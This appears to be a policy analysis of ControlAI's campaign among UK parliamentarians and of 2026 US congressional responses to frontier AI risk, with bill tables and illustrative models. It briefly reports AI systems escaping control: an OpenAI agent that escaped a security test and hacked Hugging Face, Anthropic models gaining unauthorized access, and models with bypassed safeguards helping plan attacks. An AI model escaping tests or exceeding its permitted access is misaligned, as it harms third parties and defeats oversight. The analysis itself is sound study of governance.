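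The campaign's supporters don't all want the same thing, and a count of signatures doesn't show their differences. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026). Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean guardrails, formal recognition of the threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI. A government could make that investment without passing any new rules.

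### Half of those met, or one in twenty of those approached

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. A year later, after more than 160 meetings, the rate was about 48.5 per cent, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI.

The published figures imply that roughly 47 of the campaign's 125 signatures, more than a third, came from people who signed without a meeting or before their meeting began. The reported rate of 48.5 per cent over 160 meetings excludes these people and gives only about 78 signatures. Emails from constituents produced only 5 to 10, by lgonza's estimate. The others who signed without a briefing may have heard about the campaign from colleagues or the news.

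The rate also leaves out everyone who turned down a meeting or never answered. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wrote that the campaign began with "cold outreach to all lawmakers" in the UK. About 1,700 people sit in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. If ControlAI approached them all, the rate changes as follows:

Signed after a meeting, as a share of those met: 78 ÷ 160 ≈ 49%

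Signed after a meeting, as a share of those approached: 78 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 5%

Neither figure measures the effect of a briefing. About 3 per cent of the other 1,540 signed without being persuaded in a meeting, but those 1,540 are a poor control group because most had ignored or declined an invitation. And if ControlAI really invited everyone, there is no uninvited group to compare them with.

The conversion rate also seems to have risen a lot. A third of the first 70 meetings would be about 23 signatures, so the next 90 must have produced around 55, or 61 per cent. Practice may have improved the pitch, but existing supporters had also begun to introduce colleagues, and people tend to introduce those who are likely to agree. Some parliamentarians from the first 70 meetings may also have signed months later.

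### What the briefers say they learned

Most parliamentarians knew very little about AI. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One aide said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Many politicians were surprised to learn that a model can deceive its users without being programmed to. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Some peers have no staff.

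An American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver found similar gaps in Washington. At least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. One office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that legislators working on AI may have as few good sources as the legislators Zelizer studied had on veterans' bills, and they give some support to the knowledge-deficit account. However, about half of the people briefed in Britain learned the same facts and didn't sign.

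The briefers also learned to suggest actions. One parliamentarian interrupted to ask what they could do about the problem, since they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. This fits Witte's theory of fear appeals, although ControlAI hasn't compared meetings with and without these suggestions.

Several MPs and aides warned ControlAI at the start that no politician would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Politicians did sign, and García Martínez concludes that a few discouraging reactions are too little evidence for abandoning a core message. But the signatures don't show that the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a milder statement to a comparable group, and a milder one might have attracted 200 names. Attributing the word to Nobel laureates probably made the statement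 easier to sign.

García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but noticed that a background in computer science, or a child who worked in technology, mattered more than party. Many objections were not ideological either. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others thought that a state unable to remove suicide videos from the internet could not control AI. In the support model, the first belief lowers the perceived probability of a disaster and the second lowers the perceived efficacy of any rule, so they need different answers.

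The first signatures were the hardest to get, and growth was steady from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50. After that, García Martínez writes, supporters began to recruit colleagues, meetings became easier to get and the campaign spread on its own. This spread is plausible because Zelizer measured spillover between officemates.

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23, if one in three of 70 had signed |
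| 11 November 2025 | 90 |
| Around 11 December 2025 | Just over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | "More than 125" |

The pace picked up in 2025, to about 11 signatures a month between May and November. ControlAI (2025) announced five in less than a week that November. But after California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported the hundredth signature in December, the pace fell to about five a month, so the faster growth after 50 supporters didn't last. The campaign may have been running out of receptive politicians, or its staff may have turned from collecting names to asking supporters to act.

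### Would they have signed anyway?

ControlAI clearly caused most of the signatures in the sense that nobody else was asking British politicians to sign such a statement. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza and the co-author. It is much less clear how many politicians changed their minds. ControlAI has not published measurements of politicians' beliefs before and after meetings, so a signature could come from a new belief, an old one or a wish to be helpful.

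Some supporters had thought about AI before. Viscount Camrose had been the minister responsible for it, and Lord Clement-Jones chaired a Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018. A briefing may have given such people an occasion to say what they already thought, which could be valuable to a campaign but wouldn't mean the briefing had persuaded them. But if four-fifths of the people briefed knew little about AI, most of them can't have arrived with a settled view of superintelligence.

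News is another possible cause. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development made parliamentarians more interested. But the most dramatic events came too late to explain most signatures. The campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos and seven before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. News from those months better explains what supporters and ministers did later in 2026.

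ControlAI could learn more with little extra effort. Three people can't brief 1,700 politicians at once, so when the organization starts in a new legislature, it could choose at random whom to invite first. It could then compare the speeches and written questions of the politicians invited early with those of the politicians still waiting. Conversations between colleagues would make any difference harder to detect, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a conversion rate.

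### Eight other British campaigns

Lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. They declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, ControlAI commented on a draft, and much of the data came from its staff. The post also recommends giving ControlAI more money.

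Its main comparison mixes different kinds of politician. Only 93 of the 125 signatories sit at Westminster, about half of them in the Commons, whereas some rival campaigns counted only MPs. Several others aren't comparable at all, such as a pledge by 1,152 local councillors on Palestine or Greenpeace's 223,737 promises from voters. For the campaigns that asked MPs to take a definite position, the post's own figures give these rates:

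| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A general statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour | A particular climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion calling for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and more slowly than the other two. That is still an achievement, because its subject was much less familiar. When the People's Pledge began, 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum, and Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. But Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three, and it asked MPs to back a specific bill. The post rates the two campaigns' requests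 as equally demanding, which seems generous to ControlAI.

The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth from 2005, is the most useful example of signatures leading to law. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. The campaign had more than 100 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Signatures without that much public pressure may influence a government less.

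A campaign can lose much of its parliamentary support in an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak and 49 after the party's heavy defeat in 2024. ControlAI's list should survive an election better because it is cross-party.

### From signatures to debates and bills

Some signatories went further and opened two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax began the first by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt opened the second, on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript. This support looks like the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described.

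On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled NC12, an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It would also have required a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs cosponsored it.

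On 3 June, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* still listed the amendment as not considered, and the shutdown power has not become law. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the Commons rejected other changes to the same bill, one by 77 votes to 255 and another by 151 to 258. If a change with 151 votes can fail, ControlAI's 46 or so MPs can't pass anything the government opposes.

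In October the government proposed a milder power of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. NC12 may have encouraged ministers to act, but the stated purpose is more closely tied to the summer's incidents. In September the AI minister had told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

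Sobel meanwhile introduced a bill, drawn up by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. By May, 93 people at Westminster had signed the vaguer statement. If most of the 70 were among them, support fell surprisingly little when the request became a ban. But signing a letter commits lawmakers to little when everyone knows that the government will refuse, and the government did call the bill the wrong approach.

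Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Six days later another supporter, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, was due to lead what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, so the bill had apparently not been debated there. A backbench debate like Lake's can press a minister for answers but can't make law.

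### What ministers hear

ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while AI companies concentrate on the ministers who decide what the government will support. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and its allies in official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

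The true totals are probably higher, because MPs and ministers' advisers don't have to disclose their meetings. But a count of meetings doesn't show what was discussed. Many of the meetings may have been about investment or the use of AI in public services, and companies don't always argue against rules.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, changed his position in November. On the 30th, he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI, and proposed international agreement on guardrails such as incident reporting and independent checks on developers. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he attributed the change to conversations with other leaders, the government's AI Security Institute and AI companies. He said some people in the AI labs had become worried and were saying that "intervention is needed".

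The institute had sent a letter the day before, warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, while stressing that this was highly uncertain. Burnham also cited a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. A head of government thus took a new public position almost immediately after a briefing on frontier risk, but also after months of incidents and at least several days of other conversations. ControlAI had been saying something similar for two years, but the message now came from a cautious government institute, so the case fits the theory of informational lobbying.

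ControlAI may deserve some indirect credit. It had briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over, and its supporters kept asking ministers about superintelligence. A prime minister also has good reason to credit an official institute rather than a group whose bill the government has just rejected. But the government's answers hardly changed as the campaign gained signatories. In January 2026, ministers said existing regulators would handle AI (Westminster Brief). When Lord Goldsmith, the campaign's ninetieth signatory, asked about international rules in September, the government again answered that existing regulators would deal with most systems at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

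Even the November announcement was milder than the campaign's demands. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asks companies to be transparent and offers them independent testing, but does not include a ban or a duty to report compute.

### Objections to leading with extinction

In 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that the open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models distracted from existing harms. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing bias. A witness before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a milder point, telling members it would be hard for them to separate everyday problems such as privacy and bias from existential risks.

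The British record contains one piece of evidence against the objection, in addition to the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. García Martínez found that deepfakes, an existing harm, led some parliamentarians to ask about AI more broadly. Nobody has checked whether the politicians who signed went on to spend less time on biased software or online abuse.

Ministers have raised the more practical objection that people disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it. A law against it needs a definition that a court could apply before the system exists, which is the problem compute thresholds are meant to solve. Britain also depends heavily on American and Chinese models, as Berger points out, so a British ban would do little unless other countries joined. Both objections are more about a ban than about the warning of risk.

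### Canada and the United States

Canada offers some evidence that the method works outside Britain. One ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers there in nine months, and Miotti credits the group's work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, another ControlAI representative, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings have not yet led to a law, and because most of the witnesses Miotti names come from organisations that share ControlAI's concerns, they are better evidence of access to Parliament than of lawmakers' agreement.

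In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices over about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It asks them for a global prohibition on superintelligence, and reports that constituents have sent elected officials more than 195,000 messages. These figures measure the campaign's effort, not how many members agreed. There is much more competing lobbying than in Britain. By Mass_Driver's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, although many of them would have worked on taxes, competition law and other matters besides AI.

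## Briefings, incidents and warnings in the US Congress in 2026

Members of Congress heard about frontier AI risk in several ways in 2026. In April they held a roundtable, watched a demonstration and sent staff to classified briefings. In July an AI agent broke into another company's systems, and in September people who build frontier AI models warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. By early December lawmakers had written the strongest AI bills yet, but Congress had passed none of them.

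### Three briefings in April

On 16 April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to a roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on Rep. Dave Min's website, reports that the lawmakers' worries had little in common. One Democrat feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. A Republican asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI pornography, and another worried that a model with moral objections might stop the US military from using lethal force. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

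The guests didn't agree on an answer, so a legislator could have left the meeting wanting a new rule, more research funding or a local factory. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people, but wanted the government to fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security. Republican Eric Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

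Of the eight lawmakers the story names as speakers, only Yassamin Ansari was a founding member of the AI safety caucus that formed in November. In April she had talked about the war with Iran, energy use and the climate. There is little sign that the roundtable turned the speakers into advocates, though it may have influenced people in other ways.

Later that month, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of how AI models with their safeguards bypassed could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes two Republicans who spoke to reporters afterwards. August Pfluger called the demonstration "very scary" and wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles was struck by how much of it was easy to obtain, and said Congress was "light years behind".

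These are the clearest reactions to any of the April briefings, and they came from members of the party that is usually more wary of regulation. They were also immediate reactions to a demonstration of misuse. A member alarmed by AI that anyone can already use might see little point in making developers report their next large training run. Neither Pfluger nor Ogles signed the bipartisan letter on AI that ten House members sent their leaders in September, and neither was a founding member of the caucus, though they may have supported other measures.

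OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same committee's staff that week, in separate classified sessions, on what their new models could do in cyberattacks and what that meant for critical infrastructure. The sessions also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale, so staff heard one reason to control AI companies and another to protect them. OpenAI held several other briefings for congressional committees around then, and Anthropic described its session as part of regular contact with Congress, so it is hard to find a date before which staff had heard nothing.

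### The Hugging Face breach

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, without being told to, had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code for AI models. Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also describes a bill by six House members from both parties that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

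That second bill was almost certainly the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it the same day with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

Two days is very little time to write such a bill, and its sponsors had started much earlier. Obernolte had introduced a federal AI framework in April. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan then published a joint draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency, and afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing".

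The breach probably had more effect on the timing of these proposals and the attention they got than on their content. The political scientist John Kingdon called this kind of moment a policy window, in which people who already have a solution find a problem to attach it to. Comparing the June draft with the July bill would show whether the sponsors changed any provisions after the breach.

The breach also led to more briefings. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received one on OpenAI's disclosure, and Warner spoke to the company's employees. If Warner became more worried that week, the incident and the conversation about it both contributed.

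### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

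Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares to speak out. Under the theory of informational lobbying, that sacrifice should have made him more credible. But he had worked there for only four months, so a sceptic could suspect he had less to lose than a veteran employee.

The top Democrat on one committee rejected his prediction, telling Solender anonymously "I think he's wrong" and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. When listeners are already confident that AI won't kill everyone, a warning that it might do so within four years may lower their trust in the speaker more than it raises their concern about AI. We can't tell from one anonymous lawmaker how common this reaction was. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn so much about AI.

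Coxon's effect is difficult to isolate because other warnings followed so quickly. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development over the next weekend, and that AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday. That week Senator Bernie Sanders hosted colleagues for a briefing with experts. A senator who spoke up on Thursday could have been responding to any of these events.

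Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced in 2025. In their letter, they argued that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans called the incidents "warning shots" in a letter to House leaders (Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

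### The bills

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Let Homeland Security order shutdowns | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports | Not passed; Trahan has a revised version |
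| Senate Commerce draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions | Talks stalled in September |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI; require plans before development and approval before release | Not passed |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Set binding standards; require incident reports and early access to models | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
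| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Require a licence to release an advanced model | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

Republican Senator John Kennedy planned his own AI kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's bills had a timetable for a vote. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, which Law360 covered in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

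The reporting duties in these proposals mostly concern incidents. Warner's bill would give developers 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Sanders and Casar's bill comes closer to compute reporting because it would require developers to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building a model. But it goes much further than compute reporting. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations.

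The SAFE AI Act might require compute reporting indirectly. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let a government agency limit how fast a company's models improve or what "inputs" it uses to develop them. Compute is one of the main inputs, so the agency could hardly enforce such a limit without knowing how much a company used. But most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

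The bills became stricter over the year. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models and, unlike the original, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, the original's leading Republican supporter, was still in talks with her in December but had not signed on to the revised bill. This suggests that he supported the original partly because it would have given companies one national set of rules. Cosponsor counts don't show such motives, because one member may sign a bill to control AI companies and another to protect them from 50 different state laws.

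All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Why leaders scheduled no vote

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

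The senators could disagree about more than the size of the risk. They discussed whether a federal court should have a say before the government could block a model, and whether a federal law should stop states from enforcing their own laws. OpenAI supported the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let companies police themselves, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). People who took the danger very seriously therefore had reasons to oppose the bill.

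Warner's attempt to pass the AI Safety Board bill shows the same difficulty. He asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Cruz shared the concern about safety but objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for independent judges and a limit on state laws, and described AI as a race with China. Another briefing on AI risk would not have answered those objections.

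House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry's fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some House Democrats asked him to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but the House left on schedule for six weeks. Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

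Some lawmakers who put innovation first were still open to rules. Moran responded to Coxon's warning by writing that "we need AI to flourish", but he had already cosponsored the Kill Switch Act and later helped lead the new caucus. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the idea that AI risk was a hoax, but wanted the industry to develop standards before Congress wrote any into law.

President Trump had called it a hoax. He wrote in September that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the United Nations he said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Republican considering backing a bill therefore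 had to weigh a fight with the president against a small chance that it would become law.

Companies' access to the White House may also have reduced the pressure for a law. On 29 September Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies, who signed a voluntary commitment to develop the technology safely. Afterwards Johnson praised the companies' internal controls and offered no legislation. He had already opposed new rules, so the lunch probably didn't change his mind, but it gave him a new argument against them.

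Some Republicans asked for more information instead of a new law. Senator Todd Young wanted the National Security Council to hold formal talks with AI developers about threats to hospitals and power grids, according to *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026). The leaders of the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) and its AI working group asked Trump to work with China on testing and incident reporting. Either request is easy to make for a politician who takes the risk seriously but doesn't want to regulate American companies.

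### The midterms and the new caucus

Democrats won the midterm elections in November and will control Congress from January. In September, several had promised to deal with AI in 2027 if they won. The election can therefore change which bills get a vote without changing any legislator's opinion of AI. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

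On 19 November, Reps. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Rep. Moran, a Republican, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on AI safety. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus started with 29 of the 435 House members, or about 7 per cent.

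In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers it notable that seven Republicans joined the caucus, given the White House's opposition to regulation. However, joining commits them to little. The caucus promises "targeted" rules and American leadership in AI, and its members range from Obernolte to Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI.

Many members did not need to be persuaded in 2026. Beyer, Lieu and Bill Foster had worried about AI for years, and six of the ten people who signed the September letter to House leaders also joined the caucus. Three of the seven Republican founding members come from Utah, which has only four House seats. Separate briefings are unlikely to have persuaded all three. They may have recruited each other, as the officemates in Zelizer's study seemed to, or their voters may share a concern about AI.

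The caucus plans to have developers, experts and officials brief members after serious AI incidents. Because members who are already concerned will arrange these briefings, it will be even harder to tell whether briefings cause concern or result from it.

### Rival explanations

Lawmakers mostly attribute their support for AI governance measures to incidents. The caucus's launch statement cites the July breach and three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations, but not the April briefings. This is weak evidence that incidents mattered more than briefings, because politicians have good reason to cite events that voters can read about, and can't discuss classified briefings.

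The argument that insiders' warnings increased support rests on timing. Bills on frontier AI had existed for months, but calls for a special session and a select committee came within days of Coxon's post. However, most of the loudest supporters were Democrats in an election season, when accusing Republican leaders of inaction was useful with or without the post. Sanders, who had campaigned on AI for months, credited the election. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he says AI became a major campaign issue around the country and senators are "beginning to wake up".

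Polls suggested that voters' views had shifted too. The caucus cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it. But voters can call many issues major, and when The Argument asked people in early summer for their top two, only 6 per cent included AI. Voters may also have been reacting to the same breach and warnings as their representatives, in which case those events affected Congress partly through public opinion.

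The causes may also have worked only in combination. In the support model, with a loss of 1,000, a cost of 5 and a rule that removes 5 per cent of the risk, a legislator supports the rule once they put the chance of disaster above 10 per cent. Suppose one starts at 5 per cent, and that the April demonstration and the July breach each add 4 points:

After the demonstration alone: 0.09 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 4.5

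After both: 0.13 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 6.5

The breach alone would also have left the legislator at 9 per cent and still opposed. Because the legislator changes position in July, anyone relying on a simple timeline would wrongly attribute the whole change to the breach. Nearly everyone in Congress heard about the breach, Coxon and the election, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

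### Records that could help

The April demonstration is the most promising event to study, because some members saw it and others didn't. A researcher with the attendance list could compare the two groups before and after. Here are invented figures for a committee of 30, counting members who had publicly backed some rule for frontier AI:

| | By 1 April | By 20 July | By 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
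| 15 members who attended | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 15 members who did not | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Between April and July, the first group gained three supporters and the second gained one. The demonstration may have helped, but with so few members, chance could easily explain the difference, and the members who attended might already have been moving toward supporting a rule. After the breach and the September warnings, each group gained four more supporters, as one would expect if those events affected everyone about equally.

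Congress publishes the date each member cosponsors a bill, so researchers could count new cosponsors of the Kill Switch Act before and after 8 September. They would have to allow for the August recess, when few members cosponsor bills. They should also count new cosponsors of AI bills on other subjects, such as deepfakes. If those bills gained cosponsors just as fast, the cause was probably general interest in AI rather than fear of losing control of it. To study the spring, researchers would need to use speeches and letters instead, because the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts didn't exist until 23 July.

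Attendance at closed briefings is harder to establish. Lobbyists' public reports list the chamber they contacted but not the member. A committee clerk could fill this gap without naming anyone by matching the attendance list to cosponsorship records and releasing only the totals.

The new caucus could produce better evidence by briefing offices in random order after the next incident, and ControlAI could do the same in a new legislature. Every office would already know about the incident from the news, so comparing the offices already briefed with those still waiting would show what the briefing added.
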